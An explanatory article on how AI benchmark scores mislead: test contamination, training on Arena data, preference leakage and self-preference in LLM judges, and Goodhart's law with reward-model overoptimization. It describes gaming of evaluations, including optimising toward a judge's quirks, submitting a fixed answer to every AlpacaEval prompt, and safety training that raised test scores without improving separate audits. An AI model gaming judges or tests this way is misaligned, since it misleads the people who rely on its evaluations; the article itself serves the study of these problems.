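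OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But the two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only code that resembles the reference solution, a model that remembers the reference passes where one that solves the problem in its own way fails. Near the top of such a benchmark, the remaining problems are disproportionately flawed, so an extra point may reflect memory more than skill.

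When SWE-bench Pro, a successor that uses some private code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so the difference doesn't measure contamination alone.

### Training on Arena conversations

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind on a chatbot benchmark, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They complained that a few companies received far more of the Arena's data than anyone else, with Google and OpenAI getting about a fifth each, and they wanted to know how much training on that data would help a model.

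Three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model differed only in the share of their fine-tuning data that came from Arena battles. The rest was a private mix of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data. Each version then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU accuracy |
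|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms, which is the figure people usually quote. Nearly three quarters of the rise came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues did not tune to increase the effect, and they call it a lower bound on what a company with more data could achieve.

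"The Leaderboard Illusion" takes the MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to the Arena. That is weak evidence, because nobody would expect chat conversations to teach a model the school and professional subjects that MMLU tests, even if they made it much better at writing emails. The scores also don't fall steadily as the amount of Arena data increases, since the model with the most lost only 0.6 points. Testing the models on prompts from another source, with people as judges, would have been a better check.

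### Repeated prompts, familiar requests or learned style?

The gain could have come from prompts that appeared in both the training data and the test, since Arena-Hard's prompts come from the Arena. Singh and colleagues call Arena-Hard a held-out set, but their account of the experiment doesn't mention removing its prompts, or near copies of them, from the Arena data.

Some Arena prompts recur. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and counting near-duplicates raises this to 9%. Repetition within a single month was higher, and deduplication removed about 20% of the prompts on average.

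Suppose 9% of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, or 45, also appeared in the training data. Even if the model trained without Arena data lost on all 45 and the model trained with 70% Arena data won on all of them, that would explain only 9 of the 26.4 points gained. Explaining the whole gain would require at least 132 repeated prompts, even if every one went from a loss to a win.

The true overlap could be higher than 9%, given how much of AlpacaEval appeared in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It could also be lower, because people are more likely to repeat short, common questions than the specific, complex ones chosen for Arena-Hard. Still, repeated prompts probably account for less than half of the gain.

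The model may also have benefited from practice on the kinds of request that Arena-Hard tests. Arena users lean towards puzzles, maths and programming. In one released set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A model trained on such conversations has practised for Arena-Hard, much as the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison had practised for MMLU.

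The last possible explanation for the higher score is the style of the training answers. Singh and colleagues don't say who wrote the answers in their Arena data. They could have come from various companies' chatbots during the battles, from Cohere's own models, or from a teacher model that wrote new ones. If many came from OpenAI's models, the trained model would have learned a style related to that of its judge, GPT-4o. If they were better than the answers in the other training mix, people as well as GPT-4o might have preferred the new model.

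Two more training runs would have separated these explanations fairly well. One would leave out every Arena conversation that resembles an Arena-Hard prompt. The other would keep the Arena prompts but have a single model write all the training answers, to both Arena and non-Arena prompts. The experiment measures only $S_J(T)$ for three models. It doesn't include scores on fresh prompts or scores from people, which would help divide the gain into its parts.

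The Tulu 3 models show that a score can rise a lot without leaked prompts. Their developers filtered the training prompts against their whole evaluation suite, which included AlpacaEval. *Tulu 3* reports that preference training with DPO still raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.4% to 33.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 26.3% to 49.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The filter may have missed some paraphrases, but paraphrased prompts without winning answers could hardly have raised the scores this much.

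### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators dispute several of the findings. They object that the 112% gain is on Arena-Hard, which involves no human votes, and so is not a gain in the Arena. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the figure and describes it as a gain on Arena-Hard.

LMArena's objection is correct. Singh and colleagues justify using Arena-Hard by its high correlation with the Arena, but that correlation is not evidence about models later trained on Arena data. Human voters might have seen a smaller improvement, or none. But the objection makes the result more relevant to the study of automated benchmarks, because the result shows how far a modest change in training data can move an automated score.

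Part of the dispute over data shares comes from different definitions of "open" models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

The two sides also disagree about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If N versions are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of $\sigma$, they estimate the expected bias as

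$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

With 3,000 votes per version, $\sigma$ is about 6.3 rating points, and the formula gives a gain of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical versions. This approximation overestimates the gain when N is small. The expected maximum of 50 normal draws is about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which gives 14 points. LMArena estimates around 11, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close.

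The two sides disagree more about versions that really vary in quality. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of 50 gains about 56 points, and they treat all of it as selection bias. LMArena replies that a benchmark is meant to find the best version, and that new votes soon remove the part of the gain due to luck. Both points are reasonable for the Arena, where new visitors keep bringing new prompts. On AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard the prompts never change, so a version that happens to suit them keeps its advantage.

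### Training on cases that resemble the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of safety training, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of how a model behaves in fictional dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not.

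## How much does a judge favour models trained on its own outputs?

We can't tell from Singh and colleagues' experiment how much of the 26-point gain came from a style the judge liked. Li and colleagues, who coined the term "preference leakage", ran an experiment that varied only the author of the training answers.

### Three teachers that are also judges

Li and colleagues had three teacher models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers, producing six students. They used the base versions of the small models because the chat versions might already have learned from another company's model.

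The experiment then compared pairs of students built from the same base model on the prompts of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, without a fixed baseline. Each of the three teachers served as a judge, choosing between the two students' answers. Preference leakage is the likely reason if GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own student more wins than the other judge does, while similar win rates from both judges would be no sign of it.

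### The preference leakage score

Take a match between the students of teachers $i$ and $j$. Let $\text{WR}(i,i)$ be the win rate of $i$'s student when its own teacher judges, and $\text{WR}(i,j)$ the win rate of the same student when $j$ judges. The average of the two is

$$\text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

and the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

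Each fraction measures by what percentage a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. Suppose a student wins 60% of the time when its teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average is 50%, which 60% exceeds by 20%. Its rival also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, which gives another 20%, so the score is 20%.

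When the two students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give a student. When the match is uneven, the score is larger than the gap. For example, if a student wins 30% under its own teacher and 10% under the other judge, the gap is 20 points but the score is 31%.

In the actual AlpacaEval comparison, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini were fairly evenly matched. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student only 36.8% and its own student 63.2%. The two judges' win rates for GPT-4o's student differ by 18.3 points, and the score is 18.4%. A developer would have reached opposite conclusions about which student was better depending on which judge they used.

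### Large scores with Gemini, none between GPT-4o and Llama

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both pairs that include Gemini have large scores, and the pair without it has a score close to zero. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores for Claude's pairs were 10% to 12% with GPT-4o, 12% to 15% with Gemini, and −3.5% to 0.9% with Llama. The mean over all six pairs and both kinds of student is about 11.5%, less than a third of the 37.1% maximum.

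The results held up when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. Rewording the judge's instructions had more effect, moving the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, but the pairs with Gemini stayed well above zero. A version in Chinese, with Qwen 3 8B as the student, averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. Li and colleagues report two different Arena-Hard scores for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini, 13.1% in the main results and 7.4% in the significance test.

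### How closely must the teacher and the judge be related?

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on two Mistral models, one trained on outputs from GPT-4o and the other on outputs from Gemini. That pair averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks, the highest of any Mistral pair, so the scores below are probably higher than most other pairs would get.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
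|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs wrote a new set of answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral was trained on those. The same was done with Gemini in place of GPT-4o. Most of the preference remained after the extra round of training, even when the second set of prompts was different. A developer's model could therefore pick up GPT-4o's preferences from a dataset that GPT-4o did not write, if the model that wrote it had been trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

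The bias was smaller when the judge was a relative of the model that produced the training data, rather than the same model. In the "same series" test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the score fell to 8.9%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. These older models may have different preferences from their successors. They are also weaker judges, and a judge that makes more random errors gives win rates closer to 50%, which would lower the score even if their preferences were the same.

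### Copying answers carries more than learning from labels

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score. The score was 5.2% when Li and colleagues used DPO instead, and −2.7% when they put four of the teacher's answers into the prompt as examples, with no training.

The fine-tuned and DPO students differed in their training data as well as their training method. The fine-tuned students copied text that the teacher had written. The DPO students had first learned from human-written data, and the teacher only picked the better of two existing answers. Each pick carries at most one bit of information, whereas a full answer shows the teacher's tone, layout and habits of explanation. The 5.2% therefore measures how much one round of labels passed on. It isn't an upper limit for training that uses a judge's verdicts as a reward over thousands of steps.

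The score also rises with the teacher's share of the training data. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers from the teacher, with the rest written by people or by a mixture of other models. They found no threshold below which the score disappeared.

Li and colleagues conclude that smaller students show more preference leakage, perhaps because a small model learns mainly the surface features that recur in every answer. Their figures only modestly support the link with size. In the Llama 3 family, the average score falls from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter student to 23.4% for the 8-billion one. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it peaks at 35.4% for the 3-billion model, and the 14-billion model scores slightly higher than the 7-billion one. All 13 students score between 23.4% and 35.4%, so size made less difference than the choice of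 judges. The largest student had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot.

### Judges favour their students without recognising them

A judge may favour its student's answers because it recognises them. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge to identify its student's answers. When shown one answer, the judges were right about whether their own student had written it 41% to 53% of the time. When shown two, GPT-4o picked its student's answer 52.0% of the time and Gemini 44.2%, both near the 50% expected from guessing. Llama picked its student's answer only 29.8% of the time, which is too low for guessing. It may have detected a difference between the answers but misidentified which one was its student's.

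However, the students' answers do contain traces of their teachers. BERT, a small language model from 2018 often used to classify text, was trained to identify which of the three teachers had trained the student that wrote an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So a judge can respond to these traces without being able to identify which model they came from.

Li and colleagues tested which traces matter by having Qwen 3 8B rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. They also replaced the Gemini judge with Gemini 2.0. For GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, rewriting the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, rewriting either the style or the format lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while changing the wording lowered it only to 18.2%.

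Tone and layout therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect. But Qwen rewrote every answer, which probably made the two students sound more alike regardless of what it was told to remove. A control rewrite that kept style, format and wording would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewriting itself.

Preference leakage was also lowest on maths questions, where having one correct answer leaves a judge little room for taste, and higher on programming and writing.

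### Which of the two judges is wrong?

The preference leakage score shows that two judges disagree, but not which is closer to human opinion. Suppose people would give GPT-4o's student 55% of the wins in the AlpacaEval match described above. Then GPT-4o has no judge gap, and all 18 points of disagreement come from Gemini. If people would give it 37%, all 18 points come from GPT-4o. If people would give it 46%, each judge inflates its own student's win rate by about 9 points.

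A score of zero is also ambiguous, because comparing two judges can't reveal a preference they share. It could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours models trained on its own outputs over those trained on the other's, or that both judges prefer the same kinds of answers.

Li and colleagues did collect some human verdicts. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the majority decided each one. Measured against these verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least, with GPT-4o in between, which agrees with the pattern of scores. A win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the order is tentative. (A judge might also favour its student because the student is good in ways that annotators overlook, which is a separate question.)

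The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and in the Arena. Three old models, the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models, which are related to AlpacaEval's judge. AlpacaEval ranked these three an average of 1.33 places higher than Arena voters did, or four places in total. But AlpacaEval and the Arena also use different prompts, and many models with no connection to the judge must have moved by a place or two. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged its own answers on AlpacaEval, gained one place. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage distorts the leaderboard more than self-preference does, but a difference of a third of a place is too small to support that.

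Li and colleagues published the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but its main teacher models date from 2024, and Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 before the rewriting test.

A newer study on a different task, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), used one judge to supervise training and a second to test the result. A larger model learned directly from the first judge, and a smaller model learned from the larger one. Under the second judge, the smaller model scored 0.771 and the larger one 0.577 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. The study suggests that the larger model had picked up quirks of the first judge that the second didn't share. That fits preference leakage, but the experiment doesn't rule out other reasons a student might beat its teacher.

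### Self-preference in current models

A model trained on a judge's outputs is an imperfect copy of the judge, so the judge should favour its own answers at least as strongly as that model's. Testing for self-preference is also much easier, since it requires no training.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Like the preference leakage score, the paper's main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. It subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges give it.

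All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher in a list of eight than the other judges did. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its self-preference was only 0.97 positions. The smaller Qwen model's self-preference was 0.32.

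Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average effect slightly, by 0.09 positions. Removing the list of grading criteria made almost no difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. These results agree with the finding that Li's judges favoured their student models without recognising them. They also have the same weakness, because the physicians who were to review the answers had not finished. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore be biased towards its own answers, or it might be detecting real differences in quality that the other seven judges missed.

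Other recent results are less clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave to their own answers and to other models' answers. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own answers significantly higher, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own significantly lower. The study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

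*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. It found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. GPT-5.4 gave its own agent's explanations 0.48 and the Gemini agent's 0.60. Gemini scored both higher, at 0.58 and 0.67 respectively.

### How much self-preference is just poor judging?

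A judge that votes for its own answer may be right to do so. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the scores that judges gave their own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this comparison ignores the judge's competence. A model often writes a bad answer because it finds the question hard, so it will probably also struggle to judge the answers. If it guesses, it will vote for its own bad answer about half the time, even without favouritism.

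They take the questions on which a judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, and measure how strongly the judge still favours its own. As a control, they replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, measure again, and count only the difference as self-preference.

On AlpacaEval's prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own losing answers a 37.6% chance of being the better one, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference, on average, to poor judging. After accounting for poor judging, no self-preference remained for the smallest Qwen models, but about half remained for Qwen 2.5 32B (11.9 of 22.3 points) and Gemma 2 9B (22.9 of 43.5). For AlpacaEval, a panel of three other language models decided which answers had lost, and people might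 have decided differently.

The same objection is weaker against the largest results of Li and colleagues. Random errors move a judge's win rates towards 50%, but not past it. In the AlpacaEval match, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student more than half of the wins, so at least one of them must have had a systematic preference. Guessing also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, since a judge that guessed would put them near the middle. It could explain part of the result for the small Qwen model, whose answers the other judges ranked close to last.

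### Favouring the family

Preference leakage can also arise when the judge is only related to the teacher model, and several researchers have looked for favouritism between related models without using student models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared judges with human raters and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

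Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers to 194 prompts from AlpacaEval and two similar benchmarks, but no judge saw its own answers. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

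where $b_c$ is the general strength of the candidate and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever this judge adds for this candidate. The obvious test of bias asks whether a judge supports its own family $f$ more than it supports the other three. With four families, that difference works out to $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, so a strong family looks biased merely because it is strong. Asking whether family $f$ gets more support from its own judge than from the other three judges gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength cancels.

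The correction lowered Qwen's measured bias from 16 percentage points to 7.6 and raised Yi's from slightly below zero to 7.6. The corrected average for the four families was 6.7 points, and Llama's bias was the smallest at 3.4. Li and colleagues' score also compares judges on the same student, so it doesn't need this correction.

Awuni and colleagues then checked whether the favoured answers were better. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adjusting for the human verdict did not reduce the family effect. The judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and about 25% in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference in familiarity reduced the effect by 61%. Text that is more predictable to a judge may also be better, so this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Still, it suggests how a student could benefit, since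 fine-tuning on a judge's answers should make the student's own answers more predictable to that judge.

### Judges from different companies can share mistakes

Li and colleagues' definition of preference leakage needs an unrelated judge for comparison, but a judge from another company may have hidden connections to the teacher. Kuai and colleagues looked for such connections in the mistakes of their 18 models. Two models often fail together on a hard question, which means little. If both fail on an easy question, they may share a blind spot. Kuai and colleagues' index is the average, over all $T$ questions, of

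$$a_t\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the share of the other models that answered question $t$ correctly, $Y$ is 1 if a model got it wrong and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the model's usual chance of failing a question of that difficulty. If two models both fail a question that 90% of the other models get right, and each had a 10% chance of failing, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.89. If both fail a question that only 20% get right, and each had an 80% chance of failing, it contributes 0.07. A second index also checks whether the two models chose the same wrong option.

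Both indices were high within families, as expected, but the second was also high between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies. On a separate set of maths problems, shared mistakes correlated with a judge's approval of the other model's wrong answers at about 0.45, nearly as strongly as on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between which questions the two models got right barely predicted this approval.

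The questions had correct answers, so the result is about shared errors, not shared preferences about emails. If preferences spread in the same way, comparing two judges will miss some of the leakage, because the supposedly unrelated judge will share part of the same preference.

### When a biased judge still gives the same ranking

Dubois and colleagues found that self-preference had little effect on AlpacaEval's ranking. They scored five models with three judges, always against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

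| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0 | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves, but the gaps between the models varied considerably. Mistral Large led the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 7.7 when Claude was, and by 11.2 when Mistral Large judged itself. This is what one would expect if judges favour themselves and related models. A slightly better GPT-4 could have overtaken Mistral Large with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but not with either of the others.

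*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests AI tutors on cases of difficult student behaviour, reports a similar result with current judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini model scored 11 models against fixed criteria, and the rank correlations between the judges were 0.96 to 0.97.

Adjacent models can swap places even when the rank correlation is high. In a May 2026 snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues found an average family effect of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps. Their effect and AlpacaEval's win rate are different quantities, so this compares only their scale. In their experiment, including a judge from only one of the two competing families changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

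## Why does optimising toward a judge stop improving the model?

All three judges ranked Dubois and colleagues' five models in the same order, so a biased judge can still be good enough to compare finished chatbots. Training a chatbot requires a better judge, because a developer who uses a judge to choose from thousands of candidate answers ends up with a disproportionate share of the ones it overrates. Errors that hardly affect a ranking then begin to determine what the chatbot learns.

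### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that spending follows some measure of the money supply, set a target for that measure, and find that spending no longer follows it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

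Landgrebe and Smith apply Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. They list training on test items and tuning a model toward its raters' preferences among the ways to weaken the link between a score and the ability behind it. So the two leaks have a common explanation. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are a proxy for everything people might ask a chatbot, its judge is a proxy for people, and a developer can optimise toward either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, similarly describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples.

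### Four ways for the judge's score to mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from its goal. On a chatbot benchmark, the goal is an answer that people prefer, and the proxy is the judge's score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the judge's score is the quality of an answer plus a random error, the top-scoring answer out of many probably has both high quality and a lucky error. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect. When quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

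$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an email that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this noise wastes some of the optimisation but doesn't make the answers worse.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. This captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers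 from every model, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so answers of similar quality often tied and the choice between them was random. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg did not check them against the original votes. He adds that an overall correlation can still be the right measure for ranking models, though it doesn't show that a judge can pick the best answer to a particular prompt.

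Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to answers unlike the ones on which the proxy worked. Suppose that, among emails of 50 to 200 words, people and the judge both tend to prefer longer ones. A judge that follows the same rule everywhere will also prefer a 2,000-word email declining an invitation over a shorter one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, likens regressional Goodhart to errors of interpolation and extremal Goodhart to errors of extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the results can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

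Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality even if it does not improve it. A chatbot that pads its emails with pleasantries makes them longer but no more informative. This can happen at ordinary lengths, such as when an email is padded from 80 words to 100. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

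Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal. The makers of a leaderboard want to find good chatbots, while a company that enters a chatbot may mainly want a high rank. If the company knows which judge will score its model, it can select for whatever that judge overrates. In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues gave the same answer to every AlpacaEval prompt. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism to Campbell's law, which holds that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption.

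These mechanisms often occur together. If a chatbot's answers keep getting longer during training, some of the extra length may be useful, some may be padding, and the longest answers may be far longer than any the benchmark's makers compared with human opinion.

### When is extra optimisation harmful?

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the highest-scoring answers owe their scores mostly to error.

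A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model may not prevent over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, a model can get a high average reward while staying close to its starting point, by very rarely producing an answer that the proxy overrates enormously. A bounded reward rules out this failure. AlpacaEval's judge scores each answer between 0 and 1, so one overrated answer can't compensate for 804 bad ones. But the bound doesn't stop the judge from overrating all 805 answers a little, or from giving most of them nearly full marks for the wrong reason.

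### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger, but collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score as the gold reward, the quantity that training was meant to improve.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores were the proxy rewards. They then optimised a GPT-3-based chatbot against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

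The gold reward at first rose along with the proxy reward. Then it peaked and fell while the proxy reward continued to rise, which is the pattern called overoptimization. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting model, the gold reward for best-of-n closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

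The starting model's reward is zero by definition. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces them. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so $\beta$ values for best-of-n and reinforcement learning can't be compared. The second formula fails very near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000.

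One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge, though most people would surely disagree. The curve for a single prompt is often this irregular, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

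### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n selection with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, both invented. The KL divergence depends only on n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35 and the gold reward is 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35), or about 0.90. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, but it was roughly proportional to $d$, so let it be $1.2d$ here.

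| n | KL | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

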